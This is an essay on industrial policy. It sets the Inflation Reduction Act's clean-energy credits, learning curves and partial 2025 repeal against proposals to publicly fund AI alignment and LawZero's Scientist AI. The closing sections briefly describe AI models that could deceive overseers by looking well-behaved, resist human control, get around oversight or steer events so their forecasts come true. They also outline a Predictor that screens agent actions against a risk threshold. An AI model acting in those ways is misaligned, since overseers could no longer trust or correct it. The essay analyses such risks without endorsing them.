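# What an AI version of clean-energy industrial policy would pay for

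## What clean-energy industrial policy pays for, and what an AI version would need

Industrial policy is government support, such as subsidies, public purchases, loans and shared facilities, meant to make chosen industries or technologies grow. Governments used it in the last century for aircraft, ships and semiconductors. Many now use it against climate change, paying firms to build solar panels, wind turbines and batteries that can replace coal, oil and gas. The best-known American example is the Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed on August 16, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (IRA)*. Its first title contains many clean-energy tax credits. Governments might treat artificial intelligence the same way, since the most capable AI systems also carry risks for people who neither build nor buy them.

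### Taxing, restricting and paying

A government that wants to reduce a harmful by-product, such as carbon dioxide from power plants, can tax it, restrict it, or pay for a clean substitute, meaning a product that does the same job with less harm.

Most economists start with a carbon tax, for reasons that Dugoua and Moscona (2025) set out in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*. A firm that owes $50 for each ton of carbon dioxide will cut every ton it can cut for less than $50. It still pays for the remaining tons, so any invention that makes cutting cheaper continues to save it money. A fixed limit on emissions gives the firm little reason to cut further once it meets the limit, and the firm may even hide a better method for fear that the regulator will tighten the rule. However, a strict standard such as a ban on new gasoline cars guarantees a market for electric cars, which a modest tax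 might leave unprofitable.

By this reasoning, subsidies are the worst option because they leave the dirty product as cheap as before and use public money. The economics blog Conversable Economist questioned the Act's energy subsidies partly because they were "all-carrot, no-stick." In an economic model published by Hart in 2019 and summarized by Dugoua and Moscona, a carbon price alone delivers about 91 percent of the benefit of the best mix of policies, while subsidies alone deliver 36 percent.

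Governments pay for clean energy partly because a tax would raise prices that voters see. In 2018, a planned rise in French fuel prices of about 8 euro cents a liter set off months of "yellow vest" protests. *Beyond Force*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, uses the episode to argue that governments can rarely push energy prices up. Paying first can also make restriction easier later. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, governments tightened the limits as substitutes came onto the market.

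The economic part of the answer holds even where a tax is possible, because markets misprice more than pollution. A company that discovers a better battery material pays for the whole search but keeps only part of the gain, since competitors read its patents and design around them. Economists call the part it loses a spillover. Left alone, firms will therefore do less of this research than society would want. Dugoua and Moscona cite a study of US Department of Energy grants to small businesses, in which each patent by a funded firm led to about three more by other inventors.

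Early production has spillovers too, because later manufacturers can avoid the first ones' expensive mistakes. California offered solar rebates of roughly $2 per watt in the 2000s. Van Benthem and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the avoided pollution was too small to justify rebates of that size. The rebates were justified because each installation lowered the cost of all later ones. This argument holds only if the lessons reach other firms. Covert and Sweeney found that wind-turbine costs fall by 14 to 29 percent with each doubling of experience, but that very little of the learning passes from one manufacturer to another. The case for a subsidy is weaker when a firm keeps its lessons to itself, because it then has good reason to pay for them.

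### Experience curves

How much an early subsidy achieves depends on how quickly costs fall as output accumulates. The standard description is the experience curve, or Wright's law, after the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright, who published it in 1936:

cost = a × (total output)^(−b)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, total output is the number of units anyone has made so far, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If the cost falls 20 percent per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth $51.20, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about $10.70. The first doubling takes one extra unit and the tenth takes 512, so a subsidy lowers costs most per dollar while an industry is small.

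Solar modules are the standard example of a learning curve. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a price of $106 per watt in 1976, when the world had installed 0.3 megawatts, and $0.38 in 2019, when it had installed about 579,000. Capacity doubled nearly 21 times over that period. The usual estimate across studies is that the price falls 20 percent with each doubling, although these two end points imply closer to 24 percent (the site's footnote gives 19.3, which appears to be a mistake). Estimates for batteries vary more. Dugoua and Moscona report one of 20 to 25 percent for lithium-ion cells and another of 7.5 percent for electric-car batteries. The lower estimate comes from a study that attributes a little over a third of the recent fall in cost to learning.

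That disagreement points to a weakness in the curve, which is only a correlation. Cheaper panels sell better, so some of the causation may run from price to output. Research also lowers costs while output grows. Solar costs fall in about as straight a line when plotted against the number of solar patents as when plotted against installed capacity, and engineering studies identify research as the largest single cause of the decline from 1980 to 2012. The best evidence that production itself matters comes from the Second World War, when demand depended on military need rather than price. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found that weapons got cheaper as cumulative wartime output grew, and that the decline slowed once the war ended. Buying more of a product can therefore lower its price, but probably by less than a simple reading of the curve suggests.

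Most products have no experience curve like solar's. Our World in Data gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. Nuclear plants are the difficult case for climate policy. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that building costs per watt rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. In China they halved and then held roughly steady, but they did not keep falling as solar's did. Liu (2025), in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, writes that the savings came mostly with the first several units and that newer reactor designs have pushed costs up again.

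The energy researchers Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt, whom the journalist David Roberts interviewed in *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, attribute the difference to two features. The first is how tightly a product's parts depend on each other. A phone can take a bigger battery without other changes, but longer blades will eventually break a wind turbine designed for shorter ones. The second is how much the product has to vary between buyers. A solar module is the same in India and Switzerland, while a building retrofit is different for every building. Simple, standard products improve fastest, provided their manufacturing has many steps to refine, unlike that of a stone axe, which Schmidt says takes about five. Nuclear plants have tightly interdependent parts and need customizing, and builders have to wait years to apply lessons from one plant to the next.

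A production subsidy therefore lowers costs only for technologies that have a learning curve, a conclusion that Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* draws from the same research. ITIF goes further, arguing that some clean technologies will match the price and performance of dirty ones if enough people buy them, while others never will at any scale. Buying more of the second kind means subsidizing it forever, so the money should go to research that might change the technology itself.

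### How the Act's money reached firms

Most of the Act's energy support came through tax credits, which reduce a tax bill dollar for dollar. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Provisions* (2024) gives the rates before Congress scaled back the program in 2025. The production credit was based on electricity sold and lasted ten years. In 2023 it was worth 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour of new wind or solar power, or 2.75 cents if builders paid prevailing wages and trained apprentices. The investment credit covered 6 percent of construction costs, or 30 percent under the same labor conditions, with additions for American-made materials and for sites in designated "energy communities." A $10 million solar farm that met the labor rules therefore earned a $3 million credit regardless of how much power it sold.

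A separate credit goes to manufacturers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Section 45X Advanced Manufacturing Production Credit* (2026), they earn 7 cents per watt of solar module and $35 per kilowatt-hour of battery cell, with the amounts shrinking from 2030 and ending after 2032. A manufacturer therefore earns $2,625 for the cells in a 75 kilowatt-hour car battery. A further credit for assembling them into a module brought the total to $3,375, roughly 30 percent of what such a battery cost in 2022. Quarterly investment in the factories that the credit covers more than tripled, from $1.9 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $6.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It is unclear how much of that increase the credit caused. The Congressional Research Service found no retrospective study of the credit's broad effects, and to the extent that firms would have built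 the factories anyway, the money is a windfall.

The Act also expanded the lending power of the Department of Energy, which makes or guarantees loans for first-of-a-kind projects that private banks consider too risky. Its most famous borrowers, from an earlier round of lending, were Tesla and the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which went bankrupt. Losses across that whole portfolio were about 2.3 percent, less than the interest it earned.

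Tax credits are less useful to young companies, which often owe no tax. Under ordinary rules, a business with a $10,000 tax bill and $14,000 in credits pays nothing that year, but it gets no refund of the other $4,000, which it can use only against its tax bills in other years. The Act offered two ways around this. The first is transferability, which lets a firm sell its credits. A firm that owes $4,000 and holds a $7,000 credit could sell the credit for $6,000, pay its tax, and have $2,000 left, while the buyer would spend $6,000 to save $7,000. In 2023 credits typically sold for 89 to 95 cents on the dollar. The second is a cash payment. The IRS's *Elective pay and transferability frequently asked questions* (2023) gives the example of a local government that invests in clean energy, files a return, and receives the full value of the credit as a refund. Charities and other untaxed bodies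 can do the same. Ordinary companies can take cash for only three of the credits, including the manufacturing one, and for no more than five years.

The main advantage of this system was speed, because any firm that met the written conditions could claim a credit and no official had to choose among applicants. Grants are slower; the Foundation for American Innovation's *Implementing Industrial Policy* (2024) reports that two years after Congress approved $52 billion for semiconductors, the Commerce Department had formally awarded less than $1 billion of it. But because tax returns are confidential, the public cannot see who received which credits. The developer of one Texas solar project, for example, agreed to sell about $300 million in credits to a buyer it did not name. Nearly all the credits were also uncapped, and the official estimate of their cost rose from about $369 billion to about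 $820 billion.

Two features of this system matter for any attempt to copy it. First, the credits can work without applications because Congress could write the conditions in units anyone can measure, such as kilowatt-hours sold or watts of module shipped. Second, the money went overwhelmingly to building things engineers already knew how to build. Dugoua and Moscona report that the Act and the 2021 infrastructure law together gave the Department of Energy $1.7 billion for research and development, $33.0 billion for demonstration projects, and $50.1 billion for deployment.

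### The AI side

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their largest expense is compute, the computing power needed to train, run and study these models. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, takes place both at these companies and at universities and nonprofits with far less compute.

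Developers usually have to give something up to make a system safe, and this loss is called the safety tax or alignment tax, though no government collects it. For example, a developer that could release a model in March might instead test and retrain it until June, and end up with a model that refuses some tasks a competitor's model would accept. The safety tax is then the three months, the extra compute and the lost customers. Formal models of AI races build on this idea. The closest equivalent in climate policy is the extra price of a clean product over a dirty one. If the safety tax were zero, a developer would have no commercial reason to refuse the safer method. For some methods, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, the tax is negative because the method makes the chatbot both better behaved and easier to sell.

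Private firms may spend too little on safety for the same reasons that they spend too little on clean energy. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. If a developer publishes a good way to detect deception in a model, its competitors can use it for free. Competition adds a third reason, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Firms still have reason to do some safety work, because customers dislike unreliable products and a developer that fixes an unreliable product keeps the reward. The shortfall should be largest for work that mainly protects outsiders or that rivals can easily copy, but its size can't be determined from theory alone.

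### Four tests

A clean technology can be a substitute for a dirty one or an add-on to it. A kilowatt-hour from a solar farm can replace one from a coal plant, so each sale removes some pollution. A filter on the coal plant's chimney is an add-on, and the owner will install it only if required or paid to. Dugoua and Moscona cite estimates from 26 countries in which a 1 percent change in the relative price of clean and dirty energy shifts the ratio of their use by 2 to 3 percent. When substitution is that easy, a temporary research subsidy can shift a market permanently. A safer kind of AI model that did the same work as today's would be a substitute, while an outside audit of an existing model is an add-on.

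**Does its cost fall with use?** Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the relevant cost in AI is the safety tax, the extra cost of making a system safe. A standard tool that many developers run on many models has a fair chance of getting cheaper and better with each use. An inspection that experts design afresh for every company is more like a nuclear plant, a custom project that often doesn't get cheaper as more are built.

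**Can officials tell the real thing from an imitation?** Officials can read a meter to see how much electricity a solar farm sold. Governments have had worse results with other measures. American fuel mandates led to a lot of corn ethanol, whose climate benefit is still in dispute. Chinese local governments paid inventors for filing patents, which probably encouraged quantity over substance, and Beijing canceled the payments in 2021. In AI, presenting ordinary capability work as safety work is called safetywashing. It can happen without dishonesty, because research that makes a model more obedient often makes it more capable too, and a tax inspector would struggle to tell which of the two the public had paid for.

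**Does it create people who will defend the spending?** Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a law, once in force, produces its own supporters and enemies. Subsidies need supporters more than regulations do, because a new government can find them in the budget. A battery plant has workers, suppliers and a member of Congress with reason to defend it, whereas a grant to a dozen alignment researchers has only the researchers. Even the support for battery plants did not stop Congress from cutting back the Inflation Reduction Act in 2025.

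## The Inflation Reduction Act: how it passed and why its beneficiaries did not save it

The designers of the Inflation Reduction Act expected it to build its own political support. Voters would see new factories and jobs early, while the costs would be hidden or come later. Industries that grew because of the tax credits would defend them and eventually accept stricter limits on pollution. But Congress repealed much of the Act less than three years after passing it.

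### Carrots before sticks

In 2015, Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey and colleagues published an influential version of the theory in *Science*, titled *Winning coalitions for climate policy*. Hulac (2015) reported in *Incentives to use more clean energy work best* that they looked at 54 countries, states and regions that had put a price on carbon by 2013. About two-thirds had supported renewable power first, by guaranteeing its producers a price or requiring utilities to supply a minimum share. Meckling's group reasoned that such support gives large benefits to a few well-organized firms, which then lobby for policies that penalize their polluting competitors. "Carrots buy sticks," they wrote. Kelsey added that carbon trading plans had failed in Australia and in the US Congress, where strong renewable policies had not come first. But the order of events doesn't prove the explanation, because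 a place where voters care about the climate would probably adopt both policies anyway and start with the easier one.

Researchers call this approach policy sequencing. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, including Meckling and Kelsey, proposed it in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) as a way to make climate policy stricter over time, with each policy removing obstacles to the next, such as the high cost of clean technology. They and others also recognized the risks. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner warned in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* that subsidized firms might keep excess profits and that governments might lock themselves into the wrong technologies. Subsidies also cost more as an industry grows, and early subsidies for electric cars go mostly to well-off buyers, as Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) points out. Using an energy model of the United States, Luo, Peng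 and colleagues found in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* that a government that starts with subsidies still needs penalties of similar size later.

Kelsey called the process the "green spiral," and her main example was the Montreal Protocol. The US government resisted an ozone treaty until American chemical manufacturers realized that they could sell the replacements to every existing customer. The companies then backed the treaty and later fought to tighten it. The journalist Robinson Meyer's *How the U.S. Made Progress on Climate Change Without Ever Passing a Bill* (2021) brought the idea to a wide audience as the "green vortex." Meyer argued that subsidies in many countries had made clean technology cheap, and that companies that used it had come to support deeper cuts in carbon.

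In both accounts, the defenders are companies. By the time the Act was in force, many Democrats were also counting on voters to notice a new battery plant and reward the party that had paid for it. Companies, unlike voters, have lobbyists who can tell them exactly which tax credit they depend on, so the two versions of the theory need separate tests.

### How the Act passed

Arun, in *Now We Decide the Future of U.S. Climate Policy*, calls the Act "a hodgepodge of programs salvaged from" Build Back Better, President Biden's larger, original spending agenda. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic. Democrats had only 50, so they used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. They needed all 50 votes, which gave great power to Joe Manchin, the Democratic senator from West Virginia,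 a coal state.

Manchin unexpectedly announced in late July 2022 that he would support a climate bill, and his terms shaped the result. The magazine article *The president's investment agenda is already generating a huge economic impact* reports, for example, that he insisted on removing a provision that would have promoted unions in the electric-vehicle industry. *Same old story with a different ending*, a study of the people who make American climate policy, describes the Act as a compromise that encouraged clean energy without punishing fossil fuel interests. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, according to the Star Tribune's *Five decades in the making*. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

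Paying for clean energy united the Democratic caucus, from Manchin to the socialist Bernie Sanders, while Congress had never passed a carbon price. But the Act won over no Republicans, and a law passed by reconciliation can be repealed the same way. *The U.S. Has a New Climate Law. Now Comes the Hard Part*, published in 2022 by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, argued that a future Republican president could not easily undo the policy. That was true of a president acting alone, but in the 2024 election Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

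### What Congress cut and what it kept

President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on July 4, 2025. Like the Inflation Reduction Act, it passed through reconciliation with only one party's votes and a vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. The table draws on the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* and a *Washington Post* report by Olorunnipa, *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*.

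| What the 2022 Act supported | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar power | Ended the credits for projects that neither start construction by mid-2026 nor operate by the end of 2027 |
| Electric cars | Ended the credits for buyers, worth up to $7,500 on a new car and $4,000 on a used one |
| Clean hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction forward five years, to the end of 2027 |
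| Factories for batteries and other parts | Kept the credit into the early 2030s, but added a phase-out from 2031 for critical minerals, which had none |
| Grid batteries and geothermal power | Kept the credits for several more years |
| New nuclear plants | Kept the full credits for plants that start construction by 2033 |
| Carbon capture | Kept the credit, and raised it for carbon used to extract oil to the $85 a ton paid for permanent storage |

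Most of the surviving credits now carry restrictions on companies with ties to China and certain other countries. The law also canceled most of the grant and loan programs, although little money was left in them. About 90 percent of the grant money was already under contract, according to *Energy and the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Phenomenal World's interview with Ted Fertik of the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups. Canceling the rest saved only about $6 billion in the House version of the bill. The administration has since targeted the contracts too, trying to withhold money the government had already promised (Bermel 2026, *Glass Half Full*).

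As of late 2026, the wind and solar credits are nearly closed to new projects. The deadline to begin construction passed in July, so a developer starting now has to finish by the end of 2027 to qualify. The credits for manufacturing, storage, nuclear and carbon capture remain in force.

### How members from the winning districts voted

Most of the money had gone to places that elect Republicans. Land for solar and wind farms is mostly rural, and many of the new factories went to southern states with cheap land and weak unions. *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts Republican districts' share at 85 percent of the Act's expected investment and 68 percent of its jobs. Olorunnipa reports figures from the research firm Atlas Public Policy that put their share of clean-energy manufacturing investment at about three-quarters.

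Several experts concluded that these members would protect the credits. In *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (January 2025), Mihan and Fankhauser scored every House Republican on local clean-energy investment, environmental record and risk of losing the next election. They identified 32 who might resist a broad repeal, while the party could lose only about three votes and still pass a bill. Fourteen of the 32 had already signed a letter defending the credits. Mihan and Fankhauser cautioned that party leaders might force even the signers to vote with the party, but they still thought a large-scale repeal would be difficult.

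The House passed its version on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. A week earlier, 14 Republicans had issued a joint statement supporting the credits. Thirteen of them voted for the bill, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, and the other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but had intended to support it. Atlas also ranked districts by expected investment from the manufacturing credit. Republicans represented 17 of the top 20, and all 17 voted for the bill.

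The defenders of the energy credits were weaker than another group of Republicans in the same negotiation, members from wealthy suburbs of New York, New Jersey and California who wanted a larger federal deduction for state and local taxes. Five of that group openly threatened to defeat the bill, and the House leadership gave them much of what they wanted. Fertik says there were enough defenders of the energy credits to do the same, but they never made a public threat. Some members belonged to both groups and chose the deduction. The two demands also competed for the same money, since ending the energy credits raised roughly as much each year as the larger deduction cost.

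After voting for the bill, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate to soften its energy cuts, and companies lobbied the Senate Finance Committee for the same changes. They partly succeeded. The Senate restored years of credits for batteries, geothermal and nuclear power, but still ended wind and solar credits quickly.

### What voters saw

Republican members had little reason to fear their voters. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared the 2024 presidential vote in counties that received new clean-energy factories under Biden with the vote in similar counties that did not. They ran the comparison three ways on three sets of counties. Every estimate of the factories' effect on the Democratic vote was close to zero and statistically indistinguishable from it.

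To find out why, they interviewed local leaders and workers around two large battery plants sponsored by Ford. The plant in Marshall, Michigan, was expected to employ 1,700 people, or one for every 78 residents of its county. The one in Glendale, Kentucky, which Ford was building with the Korean company SK On, was expected to employ 5,000, or one for every 22. Almost everyone interviewed thought the jobs were an important benefit, so gratitude for a factory should have been more likely to change votes in these two places than in most others.

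Few people associated the plants with the federal government. Local leaders credited their states, which had bought land, connected the sites to roads and utilities, and offered the companies large incentives. Many thought the plants would go ahead even if the federal credits disappeared, because the companies had already spent so much. The officials who had recruited Ford wanted public money for their own project and showed little interest in clean-energy subsidies generally. Only leaders of the construction and electrical unions understood the federal role well, but one said he had trouble persuading his members that Trump would undo policies that helped them.

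Politicians did little to explain the plants' connection to federal support. Bergquist and Shepherd found only one case of a federal legislator mentioning it for either plant, a tweet by Senator Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, that linked the Marshall plant to the Act. Republicans representing the two areas regularly attacked electric vehicles and the policies behind them.

The workers who would benefit most were also mostly absent. The companies still had to recruit many of the people who would run the plants, including some from elsewhere who couldn't vote in local elections. Construction workers arrived sooner, but their jobs were temporary, and Bergquist and Shepherd suggest that they felt more loyalty to the union that would find them their next job than to any one project. Opponents of the plants already lived there. In August 2024, three candidates who campaigned against the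 Marshall plant won seats on the township board by wide margins. Glendale had no such revolt, possibly because it is an unincorporated community with no local government. The state had also bought the site there two decades earlier.

Two plants cannot represent the whole country, but larger studies reach similar conclusions. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 and matched their locations to new projects. The fifth of respondents living closest to a project were about 6 percentage points more likely than those farthest away to say they had seen one, but no more likely to credit Biden. The study was too small to detect a slight effect on credit for Biden, but it rules out an effect larger than about 7 points. Governors received the most credit, 8 points more than Biden. They had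 also done more to seek it, commenting on about two-thirds of the 327 manufacturing projects in a database of statements, while the Biden administration commented on about half.

Gazmararian described one example in Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, a 2026 podcast interview with Meyer. Gazmararian had visited Weirton, West Virginia, where a battery plant was going up on the site of an old steel mill, and asked a local politician who was responsible for it. The politician laughed and said it was Babydog, the bulldog that Governor Jim Justice brought to ribbon-cuttings.

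Estimates of how the projects affected voting differ slightly. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared counties across presidential, congressional and governors' races and found no consistent reward or punishment from voters. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, found that counties with federally supported projects shifted a little toward Harris. The think tank considered three of Biden's laws together and says the shift was far too small to change the result. Even by that estimate, a Republican member of Congress risked little by voting for repeal.

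### Whether the theory failed

In *After the Green Vortex*, Ted Nordhaus calls the House vote "the nail in the coffin" for the theory. Nordhaus, a founder of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favors nuclear power, helped develop an earlier version of it, in which subsidies were temporary and meant to make clean technology cheap enough to survive without them. After 2018, he argues, Democrats made the spending a goal in itself and assumed that money in Republican districts would protect it, which gave them an excuse not to negotiate with Republicans. His favorite evidence is the semiconductor and infrastructure laws of the same period, which passed with Republican votes and which Congress left largely intact.

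Nordhaus was writing before the Senate restored some of the credits, and those that survived are the best evidence against his argument. Meyer points out that Republicans kept the Act's support for every clean power source except wind and solar, and ended support for those two in a way that spared many projects already underway. Companies, rather than voters, seem to have brought this about. Gazmararian noted that carmakers seemed to fight harder for the manufacturing credit than for the credit that went to their customers, and the manufacturing credit survived while the customer credit did not.

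Still, the constituencies the Act built do not explain everything that survived. Republicans liked nuclear power long before 2022, and the change to the carbon-capture credit helps oil companies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, favored both nuclear and geothermal. Wind and solar are harder to reconcile with the theory. As the largest and most mature of these industries, they should have been the best defended, but they lost the most. Grid batteries and factories support the theory better, because both had grown quickly under the Act and neither had been a Republican cause.

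An earlier vote also suggests that factories have some influence in Congress. In 2023 the House voted on overturning Biden's pause on new solar tariffs, a move that would have helped American panel makers and hurt the firms that install imported panels. Twelve Democrats and eight Republicans broke with their parties. CSIS found that each solar factory in a district made its representative more than twice as likely to vote for tariffs, and that this pattern was crucial to explaining the Democratic defections. The number of solar developers in a district made no measurable difference. But this was a single vote on trade with China, and members who broke with their party did not endanger the president's whole agenda.

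Other defenders of the Act say that it ran out of time. The Center for American Progress notes that thousands of projects had not begun, and a factory that has not opened has no workers to defend it. But Gazmararian and colleagues found that people near plants already in operation were no more likely to credit Biden, which weakens this argument. Bergquist and Shepherd add that passing the Act sooner would have done little for the two plants they studied, because Ford had announced the Kentucky one in 2021, before the Act existed, and both states had been courting carmakers for decades.

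The Inflation Reduction Act is usually compared with Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law that Republicans tried and failed to repeal in 2017. Obamacare's main benefits had then been in force for only about three and a half years, not much longer than the Inflation Reduction Act. But it had given individuals something they could recognize and lose, especially the right to buy insurance despite an existing illness. A worker at a battery plant would have to know a good deal about tax law to see a similar threat in the 2025 bill. More time might still have helped the companies, whose investments were growing, though no study can show what they would have achieved by 2030. The Kentucky plant's situation has since worsened. Ford announced in December 2025 that it would move both plants away from electric-car batteries and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

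The last defense is that partisanship would have defeated any design. Bharat Ramamurti, who helped to run Biden's industrial policy, told Olorunnipa that he had probably underestimated how far members would put party loyalty ahead of local business. Dissent was risky. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina criticized the bill, Trump attacked him publicly, and Tillis announced that he would not run again. But members did resist their leaders over state and local taxes, so partisanship does not explain everything. It was strongest on an issue that Trump had made a test of loyalty and on which only one party had voted for the original law.

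More Republican votes in 2022 might therefore have protected the credits, as Nordhaus believes, but there is no sign that ten Republican senators would have supported a bill close to this size. His comparison is also imperfect, because semiconductors had the advantage of being tied to competition with China, and Axios' *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law* reported that officials were also pulling back money from the infrastructure law. Republican votes seem to have protected that law better from Congress than from the administration.

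The voter version of the theory failed its first test badly, and the company version has had mixed results. Companies saved some of their own credits, but they didn't accept stricter rules, as the theory expected a stronger industry to do. The 2025 law instead abolished the fines for carmakers that miss fuel-economy standards. The United Auto Workers, whose members were supposed to gain from the new battery plants, welcomed the repeal of some emissions rules, according to Meyer, because its members share in the profits from large gasoline vehicles.

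Some of these problems might have a remedy. Bergquist and Shepherd suggest a bonus for building where unemployment is high, so that future workers already live nearby. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies*, Bergquist also points to grants for converting existing car factories, which already have a workforce. Publicizing the federal role more is riskier. Gazmararian thinks putting Biden's name on more factories might have turned Republican communities against them, and that a policy may last longer if governors of both parties can share the credit, even if it wins no votes for the politicians behind it.

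## Safer kinds of AI and defensive technology as the clean substitute

The Inflation Reduction Act paid for solar power, an obvious clean substitute for fossil fuels. AI has no equally obvious substitute. One would have to do the work that customers now buy from frontier developers, carry less risk, and be good and cheap enough that customers would give up the riskier model. Advocates of funding AI safety have proposed better-behaved versions of today's models, models with a different design, and technology that protects the public from AI that others build.

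### Alignment that pays for itself

Berg and colleagues (2025) compare alignment directly to clean energy in *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*. They work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, and wrote the essay after meeting lawmakers in Washington. They found that some policymakers associate "safety" with paperwork and lost market share. Berg and colleagues respond that alignment research often makes a model a better product, so the safety tax can be negative. Where the tax starts out positive, they expect early investment to shrink it, as it shrank the price of solar panels.

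Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers from a model they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed RLHF to make models less toxic and dangerous, but it also made them much better at conversation and many other tasks. Nearly all leading developers now use RLHF or a close variant, whether or not they care about alignment.

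The essay also lists ten research papers as evidence, and some fit the argument well. Aligner, for example, is a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful, more honest and less harmful. But four of the ten papers describe ways to get more correct answers in mathematics, commonsense reasoning or planning, which a developer would want even with no interest in safety. Another paper addresses the problem that RLHF makes a model lose some of its earlier abilities. Averaging the model's internal settings from before and after the training keeps that loss small, which is evidence of a low safety tax but not of a negative one.

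A list like this would be a poor guide for a government paying for alignment. Berg and colleagues suggest giving computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods. One reader asked whether officials could distinguish such methods from capability work that a company had relabeled as alignment. If a paper on mathematical reasoning counts as alignment, almost any improvement could qualify.

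The essay's evidence also fits poorly with its request for money. RLHF spread without a subsidy because it was profitable, and paying a developer to use a profitable method gives the developer a windfall. The economic case is better for funding early-stage research, when most ideas will fail and competitors can copy the ones that work. Berg and colleagues ask for that too, through government grants for neglected approaches.

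A more serious objection is that commercial pressure could improve only the parts of alignment that customers can see, leaving the dangerous part unsolved. Customers can see whether a model follows instructions and gets its facts right, but they can't easily see what it would do if it had a chance to act without being caught. A skillfully deceptive model would look well-behaved. One reader complained that the essay took solutions to deception for granted, and another defended it as progress on one part of the problem.

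Berg and colleagues accept much of this in a footnote. They write that such methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people), and that a more capable model has more ways to get around human oversight. In the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher likewise judges most current models fairly well aligned but does not treat the problem as solved.

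A well-aligned model replaces a badly aligned version that few customers wanted anyway. Customers are still buying a frontier model, and probably using it more, because RLHF helped make these models popular. The closest equivalent in energy is a more efficient coal plant, which pollutes less per kilowatt-hour but also makes coal power more attractive.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, wants to change how AI is designed. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with 15 employees and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Frontier developers increasingly sell agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as writing and running code. Bengio thinks an AI with goals of its own might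 deceive people or resist their control. LawZero's "Scientist AI" would have no goals and would instead estimate what is true.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes the main parts. The central one is the Predictor, a model that estimates the probability of an event or the likely results of an action. An ordinary language model learns by imitating human writing and can pick up the writers' biases and aims. LawZero plans to train the Predictor on data that separate what someone said from what is true. If a manufacturer advertises a product as safe, the data would record that the manufacturer made the claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate from all the available evidence whether the product is safe.

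LawZero also wants to prevent the Predictor from learning to influence events. A forecast can change what happens, as when a prediction of a bank run frightens depositors into starting one. If training rewarded the Predictor for such effects, it might learn to choose answers that make its forecasts come true. LawZero's "consequence-invariant training" is meant to prevent this by never basing the reward on what an answer causes in the world.

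Because the Predictor takes no actions, LawZero would use it to supervise agents that do. Suppose an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will cause serious harm, and a separate program compares that estimate with a limit people set beforehand. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the program would stop a patch with an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000.

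The main evidence for the design so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, argues first that the right training would make the Predictor accurate and honest, and then that a Predictor indifferent to consequences would be safe. It derives an upper bound on the risk, but the bound depends on assumptions about how training works in practice, and the paper lists requirements that a concrete design would still have to meet. One key question is whether a model can become very good at predicting the world without developing goals, and the paper offers plausibility arguments rather than proof that it can.

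Scientist AI may also have some of the same problems as today's language models. *AI and World Models* (2026) explains that it needs a model of the world and an inference engine to draw conclusions from that model, and that Bengio's short-term plan uses neural networks for both. Language models are neural networks too, and researchers still struggle to work out what such networks have learned.

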